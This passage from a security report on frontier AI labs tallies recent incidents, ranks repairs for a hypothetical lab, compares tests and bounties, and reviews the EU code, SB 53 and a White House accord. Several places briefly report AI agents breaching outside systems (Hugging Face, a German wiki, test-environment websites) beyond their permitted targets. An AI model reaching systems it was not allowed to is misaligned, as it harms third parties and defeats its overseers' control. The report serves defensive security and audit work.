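| AISI's tests, July 2026 | Test environment | Outsiders' websites | Models | 3 days | Unknown | No |

The last three rows record a different kind of failure, in which the victims were outsiders. That group is probably incomplete. The Slashdot headline *Gemini Breached Three Outside Systems, and Claude-Using Researchers Breached OpenAI* (2026) points to at least one more case, at Google.

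The other 19 rows concern the labs' own assets. Seven began with a publishing error, four with a dependency, three with a vendor, three with a login and two with an insider. The Mercor incident counts as a dependency case because it began with the poisoned package.

Nobody has publicly confirmed a theft of a frontier lab's weights in these two years. That fits the claim about non-weight assets, but the claim is partly true by definition. Weights sit behind accounts, machines and code, so even a theft of weights would almost always begin with something else. The more useful finding is that a perfectly sealed weight store would have prevented none of the 19 incidents.

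There is less evidence that one leak helps the next. The only well-reported link between two rows is that the files stolen from Mercor helped someone guess the address of Mythos Preview. The theft at Mercor itself followed from the attacks on Trivy and LiteLLM. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) gives broader evidence from investigations by Mandiant, Google's incident-response business. An earlier compromise was the way in for 10 percent of the intrusions Mandiant investigated in 2025, and for 30 percent of those involving ransomware, twice the share of the year before. When one criminal group passed its access to another, the median delay was 22 seconds, compared with more than eight hours in 2022. Larch therefore can't count on having time to cancel a stolen credential before a second group uses it.

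### How long detection and disclosure took

Outsiders seem to have found at least eight of the 19 problems before the lab did. This is also common at other organisations. Kutscher reports that organisations found the first evidence themselves in only 52 percent of Mandiant's cases. An article on longform.social adds that intruders had been inside for a median of 25 days when an outsider gave the warning, and nine days when the organisation noticed by itself.

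Eight of the incidents have usable dates for both the start and the first public account. The median gap between the two is 12 days, but the gap depends heavily on who needed to know. OpenAI told the public about the axios attack within ten days and the TanStack attack within two, and both times users had to update their Mac apps. The forum attack, which required nothing from customers, became public about eight weeks later, around the time Jungco (2026) reported on it in *Claude Opus 5 Helped Researchers Breach OpenAI in 72 Hours*, and the details came from the researchers.

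When models caused an incident, the victim sometimes disclosed it before the lab did. OpenAI did not know its agents had breached Hugging Face until a week later, according to Fortune (2026). Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, and OpenAI took responsibility five days after that.

### How labs compare with other organisations

Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) covers more than 22,000 confirmed breaches in 145 countries, using data from October 2024 to November 2025. Third parties were involved in 48 percent of them. That share was 30 percent a year earlier, according to Expert Insights' *Supply Chain Breaches Surge 60% To Hit Half Of All Incidents* (2026), and 15 percent the year before that, according to Security Management's *Verizon 2025 DBIR* (2025).

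SOCRadar's *Verizon 2026 DBIR* (2026) explains that Verizon defines third-party involvement broadly, including flaws in a supplier's software as well as break-ins at the supplier. By roughly that definition, third parties had a part in eight of the 19 lab incidents, or 42 percent. This is close to Verizon's figure, but the similarity means little because, with only 19 cases, the underlying share could be anywhere from about 20 to 66 percent. Verizon also counts an incident as a breach only when data certainly reached someone unauthorised, which would exclude the axios incident and perhaps some of the publishing errors.

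The difference is clearer for break-ins. Excluding the false accounts, outside attackers were responsible for six incidents, and all six came through a vendor or a dependency. If the true share were 48 percent, six out of six would occur by chance only about once in 80 times. Labs may be harder to enter directly, but direct break-ins may also be disclosed less often. Attacks on shared software hit many companies at once, and researchers publish the details within hours, so a lab that installed a compromised package has more reason to say so than a lab that can keep a direct break-in private.

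Another difference supports the same conclusion. Exploited software flaws were the most common starting point in Verizon's data, at 31 percent, compared with 13 percent for stolen credentials. Among the 19 lab incidents, only the attack on OpenAI's forum is known to have started with such a flaw, and researchers carried it out. Labs may install fixes faster than other organisations, or the attacks that exploit software flaws may be the ones that labs haven't found or announced.

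### What the record leaves out

The most serious objection is that **a state's quiet intrusion would not appear in the table**. Mandiant's median time to detection was 14 days across all cases, but 122 days for both espionage and North Korean IT workers, who get remote jobs under false identities. At that pace, an espionage operation that began after 5 August 2026 would more likely than not still be undetected in early December. Some intruders using a tool called BRICKSTORM stayed for nearly 400 days, hiding in devices such as routers, which usually can't run security software.

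The data aren't enough to answer this objection. Verizon found an espionage motive in 16 percent of breaches in the information industry, which includes software companies. If that rate applied to labs, and every break-in became public, there would still be about a 35 percent chance (0.84^6) that none of six break-ins involved espionage. State-linked attackers do appear in the record, such as the North Korean group behind the axios attack, but that attack was on a public package that thousands of people were watching.

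Larch would miss less in its own record of incidents if it kept its logs longer. Kutscher warns that the common 90-day limit on keeping logs hides how long ago intrusions began. Larch planned to keep access records for a year, but that would still miss roughly the first five weeks of a 400-day intrusion. Keeping the records of who logged in from where for 18 months would be safer, and these records are small.

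**Incidents that involve personal data are more likely to be disclosed**, because the law often requires a company to tell the people affected. This may not skew the table much, since personal data was a large part of what leaked in only three of the 19 cases (DeepSeek, Mixpanel and Mercor). Researchers and journalists revealed most of the others, which creates a stronger bias towards leaks that outsiders can see. Eleven of the 19 began with a publishing error or a public package, so a lab that read the table as a measure of risk would overestimate the risk from both.

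Incidents inside a lab can stay hidden much longer. The public learned of the 2023 theft of OpenAI's staff messages about 15 months after the staff did. According to Nolan (2026), OpenAI confirmed its agents' attack on a German wiki only after Reuters reported on it, although unnamed employees said they had known for weeks. Even a fixed flaw can take months to become public. BeyondTrust reported the Codex branch-name flaw on 16 December 2025, and it became public 104 days later, in SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI Codex vulnerability enabled GitHub token theft via command injection, report finds* (2026).

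Some leaks may never count as incidents. When Verizon examined employees' uploads to unauthorised AI services, source code was the most common type of material, and 3.2 percent of the violations involved research or technical documents. None of the incidents in the table began with such an upload, although such uploads probably happen at frontier labs too.

**Many of the leaks did little lasting harm**, as far as anyone can tell. Mercor's workers suffered the clearest damage. Some other leaks did little harm because of luck, as when the people who reached OpenAI's code happened to be researchers who stopped and reported it. For deciding what to fix, the access people gained matters more than what they did with it.

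The last objection is that **stolen weights could still be the worst loss**. The table can't answer this because it shows how often incidents happen, not how bad they are. It is also weak evidence that weight theft is rare. It covers seven labs (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral) over 23 months, or about 13 years of lab operation. Even if every theft became public, finding none in that time would be compatible with a risk as high as 20 percent per lab per year. The record supports securing ordinary accounts and suppliers first, but not spending less on the weights.

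### A method for ranking repairs

Larch needs to combine how often something happens with how much it matters. For each asset it can estimate four numbers:

- the chance that someone compromises it in the next year
- the direct harm, in millions of dollars
- the harm from whatever the asset opens next, also in millions
- the cost of the fix, in weeks of staff time

The score is the chance multiplied by the total harm, divided by the weeks of work the fix takes. It is the expected harm that Larch addresses per week, on the assumption that every fix removes about the same share of the risk.

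The incident table can supply rough starting values. In about 13 years of lab operation, three incidents began with a poisoned dependency at the lab itself. That is a rate of 22 percent a year, so Larch might start at 20 percent for the credentials in its build pipeline. For ordinary harm, a useful reference is IBM's average cost of a breach, which rose from $4.99 million to $6 million in 2026, according to Security Management's *Threat Actors Embrace AI* (2026). That average comes from ordinary companies, so it is a poor guide to the value of a lab's research.

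The third number comes from the access-path graph. Suppose an intruder with the pipeline's credentials has a 50 percent chance of reaching the signing certificate, which would cause $30 million of harm, and a 50 percent chance of reaching customers' messages, which would cause $60 million. The expected harm from what the credentials open is then $15 million + $30 million = $45 million, nine times their direct harm of $5 million.

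Here is Larch's ranking if it is mainly worried about criminals and accidents. All the figures are invented except the starting value for the pipeline.

| Asset | Chance in a year | Direct harm | What it opens | Cost of fix | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pipeline credentials | 20% | 5 | 45 | 4 weeks | 2.50 |
| Preview accounts | 25% | 20 | 5 | 5 weeks | 1.25 |
| Contractors' files | 15% | 10 | 6 | 3 weeks | 0.80 |
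| Research documents | 5% | 60 | 10 | 14 weeks | 0.25 |
| Model weights | 0.5% | 400 | 0 | 20 weeks | 0.10 |

If states are the main concern, nearly every number changes. A state is more likely to want research and weights, and has the chips and engineers to use them. It may also get from the pipeline to the weights. Larch estimates a 5 percent chance of this and a $1 billion loss if it happens, which adds $50 million to the expected loss from stolen pipeline credentials. Every fix also costs more because it has to stop a more capable attacker.

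| Asset | Chance in a year | Direct harm | What it opens | Cost of fix | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pipeline credentials | 30% | 5 | 95 | 12 weeks | 2.50 |
| Research documents | 25% | 150 | 10 | 20 weeks | 2.00 |
| Model weights | 5% | 1,000 | 0 | 50 weeks | 1.00 |
| Preview accounts | 15% | 45 | 5 | 10 weeks | 0.75 |
| Contractors' files | 20% | 10 | 10 | 8 weeks | 0.50 |

Research documents and weights move from the bottom of the list to second and third place. The pipeline stays first because an attacker who compromises it can reach so much else. Larch can therefore start there before deciding which attacker worries it most.

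The weights now have the largest expected loss of the five, $50 million a year, but they rank third because protecting them takes almost a year of work. Even so, Larch should probably assign separate staff to start that work at once, while others make the quicker repairs ranked above it.

These rankings depend on guesses. If the chance of losing the pipeline's credentials to criminals were 10 percent instead of 20, the credentials would tie with preview accounts. Larch should try a low and a high value for each number and trust only the parts of the rankings that don't change.

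Larch should also recalculate the scores after each fix. Suppose it separates its networks and cuts the chance that an attacker gets from the pipeline to the weights from 5 percent to 2 percent. In the second table, the pipeline's score falls to 1.75, and research documents become the next thing to secure.

A fix that depends on a vendor can take a long time to arrive, even if it needs only a few weeks of work. Verizon found that only 23 percent of third-party organisations fully fixed missing or weak multi-factor authentication on their cloud accounts. For weak passwords and wrong permissions, resolving half of the problems took almost eight months. Larch should ask for any such fix on the first day, whatever the asset's rank, and limit what the vendor can reach until the fix is made.

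## Testing the defences and meeting audit and legal duties

LiteLLM rebuilt its release pipeline after the attack in March 2026, but in October an attacker published malware through the new pipeline. Finishing a repair is little evidence that it works, so Larch needs to test its defences by having people try to get past them. Regulators, customers and outside auditors may want to see the results.

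### What each kind of test can show

In a penetration test, Larch hires people to break in, within agreed limits and for a fixed time. A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay outsiders who report flaws. A decoy credential is a fake key or password that only an intruder would try to use.

| Test | What it can show | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Penetration test | A working route from a starting point to an asset | Routes outside the agreed limits, or too slow for the time allowed |
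| Bug bounty | Flaws that many different people can look for in public products | Whatever the rules exclude |
| Decoy credentials | That someone has got in, and where they have been | Intruders who only read documents or never try the decoy |
| Vendor audit | That a supplier had certain protections on certain dates | Later changes, and the supplier's own suppliers |
| Rehearsed breach | How long staff take to cancel access and warn people | How an intruder would get in |

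A penetration test gives strong evidence when it finds a way in, but much weaker evidence when it finds nothing. Suppose Larch thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a route exists from its support firm to its code store, and that a good team would have a 60 percent chance of finding a route if there is one. If the team finds nothing, the chance that a route exists falls only to about 29 percent (0.2 ÷ 0.7). A second team that also finds nothing would lower it to about 14 percent, provided it doesn't overlook the same things as the first.

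All six break-ins by outside attackers in the incident record came through a vendor or a dependency, and a test that starts from Larch's public website would miss both routes. Larch should instead give its testers an ordinary vendor account, or let them run harmless code in the build pipeline, and see how far they get. If they reach something that the access-path graph shows as out of reach, the graph is missing an arrow. Larch can't authorise anyone to attack a vendor's own machines, so its contracts need to include the vendor's permission.

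To plant a decoy, Larch creates a key for an empty account, sets an alarm for any use of it, and leaves it in a settings file or a vendor's shared folder. No legitimate program needs the key, so false alarms are rare. If each hiding place has a different decoy, the alarm also shows where the intruder found the key. Suppose a file holds 20 real keys and an intruder tries five at random. Adding one decoy gives a 24 percent chance of an alarm, and adding five gives a 71 percent chance.

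Decoys also suit evaluation environments. A model that uses a decoy placed outside its permitted targets has broken the rules, whatever its transcript contains. But a decoy raises no alert until someone tries it. LiteLLM's attacker used the leaked master key 136 days after the key became public, and a decoy beside it might have gone unused for just as long. Larch should also have a tester occasionally use a decoy at an awkward hour to see whether anyone responds.

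A vendor audit goes out of date quickly. An auditor visiting LiteLLM in September could have correctly recorded that a special account had to approve each release, but the company relaxed that rule days before the October attack.

A breach rehearsal starts from the assumption that someone has, say, Dana's code-store token. Staff have to find out what it opens, cancel it, prove that it no longer works and draft the warnings. LiteLLM and Grafana Labs noticed their leaks quickly but failed to cancel every credential, a problem that a rehearsal might have revealed. Only one or two managers should know the date, because people respond faster when they expect an exercise.

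### The dispute over bounties

OpenAI paid Hacktron $6,500 for the login flaw, which revived the complaint that bounties are far below what a hostile buyer would offer. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Offering $100K Bounties for Critical Vulnerabilities* reports that in 2025 OpenAI raised its maximum bounty from $20,000 to $100,000 for high-impact flaws in its infrastructure and products. RAND assumes that a crime syndicate can spend up to $1 million on one operation, which would let it offer up to ten times OpenAI's maximum.

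In March 2026 OpenAI also opened a separate safety bounty for misuse and safety problems, including some that don't count as security flaws (OpenAI, 2026). According to SecurityWeek, it accepts reports of exposed proprietary information and weaknesses in account integrity, so it covers several assets besides model weights. A universal jailbreak, meaning a method that defeats all of the model's biosafety challenges, earns $50,000 under OpenAI's private *Bio Bug Bounty*, nearly eight times what OpenAI paid for a flaw that led to its code.

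Defenders of lower payments reply that a researcher who reports a flaw for a bounty, instead of selling it to criminals, also gets legal protection and public credit, and doesn't risk prison. They add that matching criminals' prices might tempt a lab's own engineers to leave a flaw for a friend to report. These are good reasons not to match the highest bid. A bounty only has to be high enough for honest researchers to spend their time on this lab instead of another.

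The defence that OpenAI had excluded the forum from scope is less convincing. The exclusion may explain the small payment, but the attack began in the forum.

Anthropic's public bounty is also too narrow. Its rules, issued on 7 May 2026, exclude insider compromises, phishing and other social engineering, account takeovers and dependency hijacking. Of the 19 incidents involving labs' own assets, four began with a dependency and two with an insider, so these exclusions would rule out at least six. Most of those incidents happened at other companies, but they are the best available list of what goes wrong.

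The rules also generally exclude widely publicised flaws until a fix has been available for 30 days. That gives a lab time to install the fix, but attackers can now turn some fixes into working attacks within an hour. Flaws in previews and beta products count as "non-core" for the first month, which presumably means lower rewards. The rules do not give a maximum payment.

A lab can't invite strangers to deceive its staff or poison a package that thousands of other companies use, so it has to exclude these attacks from public testing. It should leave them to hired testers, who can agree limits in advance and use harmless substitutes.

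Anthropic promises not to take legal action against researchers who act in good faith, but it decides who qualifies "in our sole determination". The promise can't bind a vendor or the company that hosts a lab's forum. Researchers must also stop once they have shown a flaw exists, and must not compromise anyone else's account. This protects users, but it makes serious flaws look less serious than they are, because a researcher who obeys the rules can't show what an attacker could reach through an employee's account.

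Larch could solve this by asking researchers to stop and report the first flaw they find. Its engineers would then trace what an intruder could have reached from there and base the payment on that. A flaw in a forum that leads to the code store would earn the same payment as a flaw in the code store, and nobody would have to break into an employee's account to prove the link.

### What the EU's code covers

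The EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) is one voluntary way for developers of general-purpose AI models to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The Act's duties for these models began on 2 August 2025, and ArtificialIntelligenceAct.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) says the European Commission could enforce them from 2 August 2026.

The code's main security commitment is fairly broad. Signatories will protect "models and physical infrastructure" from unauthorised release, unauthorised access and theft, as quoted in Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025). The Discord group's reported use of Mythos Preview through a contractor's account would arguably count as unauthorised access.

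The code's detailed measures are narrower because they apply to "unreleased model parameters", which are weights. Signatories must keep a register of every device and location that stores them, encrypt the weights, and check at least every six months who has access. The code has no equivalent list of measures for source code, signing keys, system prompts or logs.

Those assets still get some indirect protection. Signatories must require a second proof of identity at login, install software updates, look for intruders on all networks and devices, and check training data for signs of tampering. Contractors need background checks only if they might gain access to unreleased weights or the systems that control them, so Priya, the cardiologist who grades answers for Larch's vendor, would not need one.

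The code covers outside testers in more detail. They must have suitable information security, and a lab may not store or analyse the inputs and outputs of their tests without the testers' express permission. The code also gives at least 20 business days as suitable for most evaluations, far longer than Irregular usually gets.

The code calls for several of the tests described above, including frequent attempts to break in and bug bounties for public-facing systems. It also calls for "periodic personnel integrity testing", which could mean sending an employee a fake bribe. But it requires independent outside reviews only "if internal expertise is inadequate". The lab judges this itself, so one that is too confident in a weak security team could decide it doesn't need them.

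Signatories have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach once they learn that their model was involved. The deadline could apply when a model breaks into a real company's systems during a test. It doesn't seem to apply to the theft of a signing certificate if no model was involved, however many users the theft affects.

### What SB 53 covers

California's *SB 53* requires large frontier developers to write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. California enacted it on 29 September 2025 (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025), and it took effect at the start of 2026.

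The framework must describe how the company will "secure unreleased model weights" against unauthorised modification or transfer by people inside or outside the company, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), a law firm's summary. This covers tampering as well as theft, which is an improvement on many plans for protecting weights, but it doesn't cover unauthorised use. The Discord group accessed Mythos Preview without changing or moving its weights, so its access would fall outside this duty.

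Partners and contractors are largely missing too. The list of required contents in Mayer Brown (2025) mentions third parties only as assessors of catastrophic risk, not as companies whose computers hold the lab's files.

The duty to report incidents also mainly covers weights and physical harm. In a California State Assembly analysis, the definition of a "critical safety incident" begins with unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their modification or theft. Under the enacted law, these count only if they result in death or injury. None of the 19 incidents would meet that part of the definition.

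SB 53 makes companies legally accountable for their own commitments, so a lab that promises to protect logs and prompts takes on a duty that a lab promising less avoids. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by ARI, an advocacy group that wants stronger rules, objects that the state has "no systematic way to verify compliance". Enforcement depends on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The lack of verification is especially serious for the assets discussed here, because a company can hide a poorly protected signing key much more easily than a missing web page.

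Rewards might supplement enforcement. Thiergart suggested giving labs cheaper power or exemptions from building regulations if they reach a high security level. But if governments used RAND's levels for this, they would mainly reward the protection of weights.

### The labs' own frameworks

SB 53 holds a lab to what it has promised, so the wording of the lab's framework matters. The quickest way to judge a framework is to see what the lab promises to protect or secure, then check whether the promise applies now or only after a model reaches some level of ability.

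The labs' published promises differ in which assets they cover. Anthropic's May 2025 report reserves its most detailed controls for the weights. Its statement that a wider programme covers other assets is too general for an auditor to test. The framework quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* covers code only under certain conditions. xAI counts system prompts among its safeguards, so an auditor should ask who can change them. Auditors should read OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's frameworks the same way, using the version in force on the day of the audit.

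### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX (which now owns xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of oversight: internal controls on models, an internal team that checks those controls, an outside auditor, and an independent committee of the board.

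The accord originally had no deadlines. After a meeting on 3 December, the White House announced that each company had agreed to form its internal team and hire its auditor by 31 December. The companies will also announce their plans for technical controls by then. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and each company will aim to have its board committee meet by the same date.

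These promises are voluntary. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no new legal requirements. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. A company can therefore meet the December deadline by signing a contract.

The external auditor's scope is narrow for protecting non-weight assets. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report, says the auditor's job is "to monitor model safety". The planned controls concern how models behave, including whether they "access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". That description fits the incidents at Irregular, Hugging Face and AISI, in which models reached outsiders' systems, but none of the 19 incidents involving the labs' own assets. A company could still choose to give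 its auditor a wider job.

| | EU code | SB 53 | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Force | Voluntary way to meet a binding law | Binding on large developers | Voluntary |
| Weights | Detailed measures | Yes | Not mentioned in the published scope |
| Code, keys, prompts and logs | General network security only | Only if the lab promises it | Not mentioned |
| Partners and contractors | Some contractors and outside testers | Only if the lab promises it | Not mentioned |
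| Deciding words | "unreleased model parameters" | "secure unreleased model weights" | "monitor model safety" |

### How a lab could pass on paper

Suppose an auditor visits Larch in February 2027. Larch has a complete register of its weights, follows its published framework, and has met every date in the accord. Its policies require laptops to wait 24 hours before installing a new package and two engineers to approve every release.

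The waiting period works on 392 of Larch's 400 laptops. The auditor checks ten at random, finds that all ten have it (the chance of this is about 82 percent), and reports that the policy is in force. A month later, one of the other eight installs a poisoned package, much as two OpenAI devices did before the company had finished rolling out its new settings. The intruder takes tokens belonging to two engineers who have used that laptop and uses them to start and approve a release, so the altered app goes out with a valid signature.

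Larch's documents were accurate except about eight laptops, and the weights never moved. The auditor could have found the problem by asking for the settings of all 400 laptops, which a device-management system can list in minutes, and by trying to approve a release with two copied tokens.

### A checklist for auditors

An auditor should choose the samples, watch the tests and keep dated copies of the results. Sharma, in *The OpenAI-TanStack incident shows why EU AI Act deployers need supplier-incident evidence*, argues that companies using a supplier's AI need to record what an incident meant for their own systems, as well as keep the supplier's public statement. Keeping more than one statement is also useful because reported dates can differ. Sharma gives 26 June as OpenAI's deadline for certain Mac updates, but OpenAI's notice of 13 May gives 12 June.

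| Question | Evidence to ask for | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Does the lab know what it has? | Every copy of three assets that the auditor picks, compared with login records and cloud bills | A copy or account missing from the inventory |
| Could a release contain private files? | The contents of the latest public package, and the result of a trial release with a planted source map | The trial release goes through |
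| Do machines wait before installing new packages? | Settings from every laptop and build machine, and a live attempt to install a package published that morning | Any machine without the setting |
| Who can sign software? | The signing log for the last ten releases, matched to approvals from separate devices | A signature without an approval, or one person able to give both |
| Do leaked credentials stop working? | The result of trying each old credential after the last leak | Nobody tried them |
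| Does a forum login work anywhere else? | The result of presenting the forum's token to every service in the inventory | A service that accepts it, or that nobody tested |
| Who is using the preview models? | Accounts that received answers last week, compared with a separately kept list of approved people | An account that nobody can explain |
| Can the lab cut off a vendor? | Timings from the last rehearsal, and a request for a file the vendor should have deleted | Access still works, or the vendor finds the file |
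| Are test environments isolated? | Connection checks from runs the auditor picks, including one with the connection deliberately open | The check misses the open connection |
| Does the lab delete what it promises to? | A search for a made-up phrase that a tester typed in before the last deletion date | The phrase turns up in a log or supplier's account |
| Are the live prompts and flags the approved ones? | Fingerprints taken from running servers, compared with the approval record | A difference, or a change with no named approver |
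| Would anyone notice an intruder? | The response when the auditor uses a decoy credential at night | Nobody calls before morning |
| Would the lab warn others in time? | Time-stamped first warnings from the last incident or rehearsal | The lab waited until it had all the facts |
| What do the tests leave out? | The limits of the last penetration test and the bounty rules, marked on the access-path graph | A route to a valuable asset that no test covers |
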